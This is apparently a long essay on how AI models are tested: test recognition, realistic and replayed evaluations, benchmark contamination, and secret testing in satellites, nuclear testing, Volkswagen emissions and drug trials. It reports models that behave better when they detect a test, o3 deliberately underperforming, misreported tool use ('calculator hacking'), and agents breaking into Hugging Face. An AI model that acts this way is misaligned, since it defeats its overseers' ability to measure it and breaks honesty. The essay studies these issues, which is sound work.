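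A newer model may change its behaviour just from learning that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. One added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

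Most of this evidence is about how models behave, but recognizing a test can also distort a capability score. OpenAI gave o3 a question-and-answer test and let it learn that a high score would have an unwelcome result, such as preventing the model's release. The released version deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% earlier in training. A developer that relied on this score could underestimate what the model can do.

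*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### More realistic tasks

Testers can reduce *a* − *b* by removing whatever gives the test away. In the GPT-5.2 study, the clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In tests of agents, another AI model often plays the user and simulates the software tools' replies, and it may invent tools that are suspiciously convenient.

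To make a test hard to recognize, Souly and colleagues imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, including its tools and detailed instructions. They used the imitation to run ordinary tasks taken from their own institute's use of Claude Code. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one imitated and one real, and asked which came from a test. The best model picked correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

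The models still recognised the scenarios AISI cared about most, in which an agent doing safety research had an opportunity to sabotage it. The task itself was the clue, since even a perfect imitation of the software can't hide that a situation is unusual. Realistic tasks let testers choose which danger to study and define success beforehand, but many serious risks arise only in unusual situations, so tests of more extreme dangers are harder to disguise.

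OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns, according to Infobae, that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes running the model inside the real agent software to avoid imitation errors.

### Tests built from real conversations

A tester can also start from what users wrote. OpenAI gives each new model real prompts on which its earlier models misbehaved. Another method, LURE, replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end. This gives the model a long, real history, although the last request may still look out of place.

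These tests find faults efficiently because they concentrate on hard cases. After an incident during internal use of a new model, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into tests, and found that improvements on them led to safer behaviour in real use. But because the cases are chosen this way, the error rates can't be used to predict how often users will meet a fault. The tests also favour the weaknesses of old models over those that a new one may have.

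### Replaying past traffic

Williams and colleagues avoided this selection by drawing conversations at random. They cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check how well the test had predicted the model's behaviour. Replaying old conversations doesn't expose anyone to the new model's answers, as an experiment on live users would.

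The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The replays looked far more natural to the model than ordinary tests did, and all three measures in the table above stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real traffic. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the collected hard prompts.

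Its forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts in only 11 of 20 categories beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for information. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

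Rare failures are harder to catch. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, replaying 1 million of them has about a 10% chance of including it, and the tester needs to replay about 30 million for a 95% chance. Old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do.

Agents pose a further difficulty because their work depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and past tool responses. A judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the code and past responses, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

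Privacy limits which conversations a company can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats and business accounts, so the result may not hold for the excluded traffic. It published only totals and removed identifying details automatically, which can miss details that identify someone only in context.

Like product tests, replays lack known answers, and this matters most when testers are measuring capability. A grader can often spot forbidden material in a reply, but it can't easily judge whether a legal argument is sound or a new proof is correct, especially if the model under test knows more than the grader. Replay is therefore better for estimating how often a model misbehaves than for finding the limit of its ability. To find that limit, testers still need tasks with known answers, which tend to look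 like tests.

Outsiders can't replay a company's private traffic, but they can use public collections of conversations. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

### Whether publishing the methods spoils them

Developers train models on text from the internet, including papers about how to test models, so publishing a test method might teach later models what tests look like. Models show signs of having absorbed this literature. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon, while reasoning about a possible misdeed, wrote that it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". When an OpenAI model in training reasoned about its tests, it named Redwood Research, a safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI".

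This is a reasonable argument for withholding particular scenarios and transcripts, which a model could recognise almost word for word, but a weaker one for hiding the general method. GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's private tests about as reliably as the public ones because they had the same exam-like form. The rise to 20.6% also happened while the model was being trained on graded tasks, although that training may have brought out things it had learned from earlier data. A developer could measure the effect of publication by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes papers on testing, then comparing how well they recognise new tests.

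Publication weakens some methods less than others. A model that has read about replay knows that any conversation might be a test, but not which ones are. If it behaves well everywhere as a precaution, the replay still gives an accurate forecast.

Keeping a method secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Li and colleagues could not have shown that the choice of questions distorted earlier measurements if Needham and colleagues hadn't published theirs. A developer can keep its current scenarios private until it retires them and still publish the procedure, the share of cases in which the model recognised the test, and the estimated effect on the score.

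## Keeping the test questions secret

Even a test that looks exactly like real use can mislead if the model saw the questions or answers in training, a problem called contamination. Contamination is usually accidental, because developers collect training data from the public internet, where people copy benchmarks, discuss them and post solutions.

Suppose a share *c* of the test questions has leaked, and the leaked questions are as hard as the rest. If the model solves a share *q* of the leaked questions and a share *p* of the others, its score is (1 − *c*)*p* + *c* *q*, which is *c*(*q* − *p*) higher than it would be without the leak. For example, if 20% of the questions have leaked and the model solves 90% of those but 50% of the others, the leak raises its score from 50% to 58%. The tester sees only the total, so they cannot tell that the extra 8 points come from the leak rather than from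 ability.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see, though the original human fixes are on the internet.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the software, Django, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

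OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every problem. GPT-5 had the answers and could use 15 turns to try different approaches. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's identification number alone.

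OpenAI competes with the makers of two of these models, but it published transcripts that readers can compare with the original repairs. The transcripts are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI did not publish how many problems they had seen, so the audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to their scores.

The audit also found errors in the benchmark itself. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) seriously flawed. Most of the flawed problems had tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair or checked for something the description left out. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, reproducing the original repair from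 memory is one of the few ways left to gain points.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. By July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too.

### From marked files to locked ones

The mildest defence leaves the test public but puts a canary string, a unique code, into every file so that developers can delete any document containing it from their training data. This fails if a developer doesn't run the filter, or if someone copies a question without the code. It would have done little for SWE-bench Verified, because the code repairs it uses were already in public code collections before anyone turned them into a test. OpenAI also recommends putting a password on posted test data, which keeps out the programs that collect training text but not a person who has the password.

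Testers can also write new questions after the model's training data cutoff. Only the writers and reviewers know these questions until the test begins. First Proof, which Nature described as the most scrupulous mathematics test for AI so far, gave four systems ten research-level problems that were absent from their training data. Specialists then met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

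Once testers publish such questions, the next generation of models may train on them. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of AI competitions, therefore calls for a steady supply of new tasks. But earlier publications can still help a model answer a new question. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved an unpublished problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

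A semi-private test set is unpublished, but the tester sends its questions to AI models through their makers' online services. The non-profit ARC Prize uses such a set for its ARC-AGI puzzles, which measure how well a system learns something new. Companies rarely hand over their best models, so ARC Prize has to send its questions to their servers. It requires every company to agree to keep no data, but accepts that questions may leak over time. It also turns off web search, because a model's search queries could reveal the puzzles. About once a year, it releases a new version of the test with new tasks.

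ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. The gap also narrows when a model solves nearly every task, so the comparison is ambiguous for such models. For ARC-AGI-3, a leak of the semi-private tasks should instead widen the gap, because the public tasks are harder.

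The strictest option is a fully private set, which only a few trusted people can see. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the 120 private ARC-AGI-2 tasks as "theoretically free from leakage". Competitors submit their programs, which run without internet access. During the contest, competitors see only their scores on the semi-private tasks, so they can't adjust their programs to the private ones. But the ARC Prize foundation notes in its rules that the ban on internet access excludes GPT, Claude and every other model that runs on its maker's servers, so these models can't be tested on the private tasks.

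### Who had access to FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or type them into common online editors. Many people assumed that only Epoch would hold the questions and run the test.

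On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when the previous best was 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, published the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the first four versions had not mentioned. The following month, a user of the forum LessWrong complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that even people who had written problems didn't know about the connection.

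Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred the institute from naming its funder until around o3's launch. It had also barred Epoch from disclosing that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch conceded that many had never heard this.

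In Scheppele's terms, the questions were a shallow secret and OpenAI's access to them was a deep one. The contributors had kept the questions confidential without knowing that OpenAI already had them.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters on the post wanted this in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help, since outsiders could hardly check it and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running the test on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raised the score, much as companies choose among private variants on Arena. OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3.

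Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on a hold-out set, The Decoder reported. Epoch was still writing that set, although Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that it already existed. OpenAI was to receive the set's 50 questions but not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this the illusion of a hold-out, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the questions in advance. He was right that withholding solutions doesn't stop a company that wants to cheat, but it does protect against a more likely failure, in which the answers get into the training data by mistake.

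Epoch later added Tier 4, a group of even harder problems, and kept 20 of them entirely from OpenAI. The table shows the arrangement when Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, before correcting the benchmark.

| Problems | Number | OpenAI has the questions | OpenAI has the solutions | Solved by GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No | 42% |
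| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The earlier GPT-5.2 Pro had also done better on the held-out Tier 4 problems (10 of 20 solved) than on the shared ones (5 of 28). In *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI described this as "no evidence of over-fitting".

These results make a large unfair advantage unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 21 percentage points or more. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which would hide any benefit from seeing the others. Epoch could check this by testing models from companies that had no special access to either group. If those models show the same pattern, the held-out problems are probably easier.

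### Errors in 42% of the problems

FrontierMath's problems went through peer review before Epoch AI used them. Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 contained an error. But in May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338.

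Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed much the same. This is plausible, since a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer. Epoch had already found two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and had to give several models credit for correct answers. The errors therefore matter less for comparing models than for estimating what share of such problems a model can solve.

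Errors in the old answer key could also help detect contamination. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may have made the author's mistake independently. But if an OpenAI model repeated these errors much more often on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems, it would probably have seen the key.

Secrecy kept FrontierMath's questions out of public training data, but it also meant that mathematicians who might have noticed the errors couldn't see the questions. OpenAI was the only outside organisation that had most of the answers. Publishing questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI audited it, and one of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained a meaningless formula for about four months before a reader reported it.

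### Checking a test without giving it away

Testers can publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest secret. Epoch has released 12 FrontierMath problems, along with records of how models tried to solve them. If 42% of all the problems contain errors, a random sample of 12 should include about five faulty ones and has about a 0.1% chance of including none. Even a small random sample can therefore expose a badly flawed test, as long as the testers pay experts to check it. Choosing the best problems instead would make the test look better than it is.

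A tester can also retire a whole set and publish it, so that outsiders can check old scores. Glazer has suggested collecting about 30 new problems at a time, testing all the models on them at once and then making the problems public. Replacing each set costs money. Epoch advertised payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 300 new ones would cost between $90,000 and $300,000, before the cost of any review. Epoch would also need OpenAI's permission to publish the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owns.

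Independent custody means that an organisation with no model in the test holds the questions. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but gives them no special access to its unpublished tasks. Its staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result. A custodian can also publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions, a code that would reveal any later change to them.

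But even an independent custodian has to show the questions to the model. When technical problems interrupted its usual procedure, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website. The 20 questions it was keeping from OpenAI therefore passed through OpenAI's servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch also lets models search the web, which ARC Prize forbids.

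Disclosing who paid for a test and who can see its questions is easier than any of these measures and reveals nothing about the questions. Epoch has promised to tell contributors about both before they start work, and FrontierMath's results page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers of the o3 announcement could have treated the 25% score more cautiously if they had known about OpenAI's funding and access.

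For some kinds of mathematics, testers don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI has assembled 68 public problems that were still unsolved, all stated in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A model can't memorise a solution that nobody has found, and anyone can look for mistakes in the questions. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. A Google project had already translated 50, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. Once a proof becomes public, later models can learn it.

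## Secret tests in weapons, spying, cars and medicine

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public within two months of the benchmark's announcement. Governments and companies in other fields have kept secrets about their tests for much longer. Four well-documented examples are American spy satellites, muffled nuclear explosions, Volkswagen's diesel cars and unpublished trials of antidepressants.

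### Spy satellites disguised as research

The US government hid the purpose of its first spy satellites because it could not easily hide the rocket launches. From 1959, the Air Force launched them under the name Discoverer, which it presented as a research programme whose aims included sending animals into orbit. This cover story also explained why capsules came back to Earth by parachute. In the secret programme, called CORONA, the capsules carried film of the Soviet Union and other countries.

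The CORONA satellites took pictures from August 1960 until May 1972, according to *Corona Facts*, a fact sheet from the NRO, which runs US spy satellites. The Air Force dropped the Discoverer name in 1962 and stopped explaining the launches. Soviet radar could follow the satellites, so the main secrets were the quality of the cameras and what they had seen. In 1978, President Jimmy Carter confirmed that the United States photographed other countries from space, but CORONA itself remained classified for another 17 years. By the time Vice President Al Gore announced the release of some 800,000 images in February 1995, some of the key participants had died, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold*.

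No leak or outside investigation forced this disclosure. The CIA's *Corona Declassification 1996* explains that the end of the Cold War had made people interested in using satellites for environmental studies. In July 1993, a CIA working group was planning a conference on satellite intelligence for February 1994 and expected few problems, but the announcement did not come until February 1995. President Clinton's order of 22 February released the images and required officials to review pictures from other satellites regularly.

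The satellites stayed secret long after they went out of use. *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance* (Perry, 1973), a classified volume about the programme, existed in five copies. Its cover gave the date of automatic declassification as "impossible to determine".

### Muffled nuclear explosions

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so it puts less pressure on them. The rock springs back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this "decoupling".

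The United States tested how well the method worked. In October 1964, it exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb, Salmon, in a salt dome in Mississippi. According to *Sterling revisited*, this left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres, where the United States later exploded a 0.38-kiloton bomb, Sterling. *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* describes this second explosion, on 3 December 1966, as the first decoupled underground nuclear test. Seismologists found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 72, and a later analysis confirmed the figure. Earthquake magnitude is logarithmic, so this lowers it by log₁₀ 72, or about 1.9. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* reports that Soviet scientists ran a similar pair of explosions in a salt dome at Azgir in 1971 and 1976.

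A larger bomb needs a larger cavity. In the same rock and at the same depth, the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the bomb's yield, so its radius grows with the cube root. If Sterling is the standard, a bomb of *W* kilotons needs a radius of about

*r* = 17 × (*W* / 0.38)^(1/3) metres.

For 0.3 kilotons, this gives 16 metres, and the builders have to remove about 16,000 cubic metres of rock. For 20 kilotons, it gives 64 metres and about 1.1 million cubic metres, which would be hard to hide from satellites. Blasting out the cavity with another bomb doesn't help, because Salmon was 14 times as powerful as the explosion its cavity later helped to muffle. Decoupling therefore suits small tests much better than large ones.

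A country could also set off a small bomb during a large mining blast so that the two signals overlap. Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, and seismologists can check the signal for that pattern, but a small test might still escape notice.

Fear of hidden tests influenced both treaties and monitoring. Sterling was part of Vela Uniform, a US research programme on detecting underground explosions. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, partly because governments could not agree on how to verify a ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers all nuclear tests, and its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide monitoring network. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) quotes the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, as saying that the network can detect explosions equivalent to about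 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty provides other ways to investigate a suspected test, but these are not available until it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

In February 2026, the US government accused China of carrying out a decoupled test on 22 June 2020. Floyd replied that the network had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test that day. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, searched public seismic data and also found no sign of one, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

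NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes the further details that the US State Department then gave. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75 from China's test site, about 450 miles away. Christopher Yeaw, the official who presented the evidence, saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020* reports that he also ruled out a mining blast. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, agreed that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion. But he thought it could still be a natural event, because the signal was weak and the data came from only one station. The CTBTO now said that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not tell what had caused them. China denies the accusation.

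The public data do not settle the matter, because a successfully muffled test would also produce a weak signal. The United States is still working on how to detect such tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports on an experiment with ordinary explosives that should make them easier to spot.

### Cars that recognised the test

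US regulators usually measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory while its wheels turned on rollers. Volkswagen's engine software looked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved while the car followed a standard pattern of speeds. When it detected a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on, and it reduced them on the road. Regulators call such software a "defeat device". In the formula for evaluation awareness, *a* was close to 1 and *b* close to 0, so the laboratory tests missed nearly all of the difference in behaviour.

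The tests that exposed this began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict limits. The researchers were not looking for fraud. The ICCT asked for bids in November 2012 to test diesel cars sold in the United States, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions centre at West Virginia University. CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014* puts the cost of the tests at about $50,000, citing Reuters, and says the team rented the three cars.

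The team put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on set routes in California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car also travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and that California's regulator tested two of the three cars in its laboratory. According to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as the US standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much. The comparison with the laboratory showed that the cars' emission controls could work.

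The concealment continued after the team finished its report in May 2014. Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* describes how Volkswagen disputed the findings and then carried out a voluntary recall that did not fix the problem. Regulators ran further tests and refused to approve the next year's models until the company explained the results. On 3 September 2015, more than two years after the road tests, Volkswagen's engineers admitted using a defeat device. The company had by then sold about half a million cars with the device in the United States, some as early as 2009.

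A week after announcing the violation, the US Environmental Protection Agency warned manufacturers that it might add tests to look for defeat devices. Keeping such tests secret is useful because carmakers can't easily program a car to recognise a test they don't know. Independent groups and governments in Europe also tested other makes on the road, and ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) combined their results. From 2017, the European Union required new models to undergo a road test with portable equipment. According to ICCT, the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that carmakers can't justify a defeat device that operates for most of the year in normal driving.

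### Unpublished drug trials

Drug companies that left unfavourable trials unpublished hid them from doctors and patients, but not from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the FDA every trial it will use in its application, state in advance how it will analyse the results, and later submit the data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The reviews of the newer drugs were on the FDA's website, but the researchers got those of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

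The files covered 74 studies with 12,564 patients. The table shows what a doctor could find in the journals.

| FDA's judgement of the study | Studies | Published with the same conclusion | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Unpublished |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 studies (94%) looked positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues also calculated each drug's effect size, which is its average advantage over a placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals but 0.31 in the files, so doctors who had only the journals would have overestimated how well the drugs worked.

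Missing studies account for only part of this difference. In the FDA's data, the published studies had an average effect of 0.37. Leaving out the other studies therefore raised the figure by about 0.06, and reporting the published ones too favourably added about 0.04. In the 11 studies published as positive, for example, the articles highlighted a different result from the one the company had originally chosen as its main measure. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them.

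By then, the rules were already changing. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for concealing unfavourable studies of an antidepressant in children. In 2005, leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a duty to post the results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, companies must now register a trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days after the first patient enrols, and post a summary of the results there within 12 months after the main data collection ends.

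Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. The paper lists five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, as unpublished, and none of them had a registration number. This fits the idea that registration makes trials harder to hide, but five trials of a single drug are weak evidence.

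Many companies and researchers still do not obey the law. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers had no results on the website. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The agency can seek fines, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), the government can also withhold grants. But formal action is slow. The most recent formal letters went to two companies in October, and recipients have 30 days to act before the agency can take further steps (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). The Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, tracks compliance because the FDA does not do so publicly.

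Companies are better at completing trials and publishing the results when the FDA has asked for a particular study. A July 2026 study looked at trials the agency had requested when approving drugs. Companies had completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. A regulator that expects a specific result can notice when it is missing. The general law also has large gaps, since it exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest in humans.

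### Why some secrets lasted longer

| Case | Traces outside | Who knew | Could outsiders measure it themselves? | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | Launches, orbits and returning capsules | Staff at several agencies and companies | They could track the satellites but not see the film | About 34 years after the first pictures |
| Alleged Chinese test | A weak seismic signal | Unknown | Yes, but without a clear result | More than 5 years, and still disputed |
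| Volkswagen | Exhaust from every car | Some engineers and managers | Yes, with a rented car | About 6 years after the first sales |
| Antidepressant trials | Few, apart from records and patients | Companies, doctors running the trials and the FDA | Only by running a new trial | Up to 20 years after the drug's approval |

The number of people who know a secret does not reliably predict how long it will last. Suppose each of *N* people has the same independent chance *p* of revealing it in any year. The probability that the secret lasts *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). If 1,000 people had known about CORONA for 34 years, *p* would have to be about 1 in 50,000 for the secret to have an even chance of surviving. A rate that low is plausible only when people face severe penalties for talking and most of them believe in the reason for secrecy. Far fewer people needed to know about Volkswagen's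 software, but outsiders could expose its effects without their help.

Cheap outside measurement made the biggest difference in these cases, but official powers were still needed. Volkswagen confessed only when regulators could stop it from selling cars. Doctors could not check a drug as cheaply as outsiders could test a rented car, because repeating a drug trial takes hundreds of patients and a great deal of money. They depended instead on records that the companies had been required to produce.

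### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Volkswagen case is the closest parallel to AI testing. A released model, like a car, is available to anyone who pays, so outsiders can compare its behaviour in ordinary use with its test results. But they can't take the model apart as they could a car, and its maker can change it overnight or give different versions to different accounts. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the test, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so investigators may find neither an engineer who is responsible nor code written to detect tests.

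Unpublished clinical trials resemble the private model variants tested on Arena whose scores are never published. Trial registration works as well as it does partly because trials are slow, have a clear start, and involve patients, hospitals and ethics committees. AI developers can run hundreds of automatic tests on unfinished versions of a model in a day, so a register of AI tests would need a rule for which ones must be registered.

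The comparison with nuclear tests is weakest, because a software test leaves few traces outside the company. It runs on the same computers as training and customer requests, and an observer who measures a data centre's electricity use can't tell which is running. OpenAI's test of July 2026 left traces only because its agents broke into Hugging Face. The CTBTO can also state roughly how large an explosion must be for its network to detect it. Nobody can give a similar threshold for AI tests, so a lack of evidence that a company has run one is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

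Outsiders therefore depend mostly on the developer's records and staff. An internal test may involve only a small team. If 20 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the test has a 67% chance of staying secret for two years.

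## Government tests of AI models behind closed doors

Government testers are in a better position than other outsiders because some developers let them examine a model before anyone can buy it. In exchange, the government keeps much of what it learns confidential.

In the United States, a small office within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, has handled most of this work. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that President Trump had by then begun to call AI "super intelligence".

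### How a test runs

In the United States and Britain, the developer and the agency first sign a voluntary agreement. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines what these agreements allow.

The developer gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, which matters most when the correct answer is secret. For example, to judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon would work, a tester may have to compare it with information that the developer's staff aren't allowed to see.

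The testers then tell the developer what they found so that it can fix problems before release. CAISI can't order changes, and in its announcement it mentions only "voluntary product improvements". The government may also publish a report, but it doesn't commit to doing so in the announcement.

CAISI's predecessor had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST wrote in May 2026 that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's policy, evidently meaning these two. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* instead treats the three new agreements as the renegotiated ones. Either way, five leading developers had now agreed to government testing.

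### More than 40 tests and few reports

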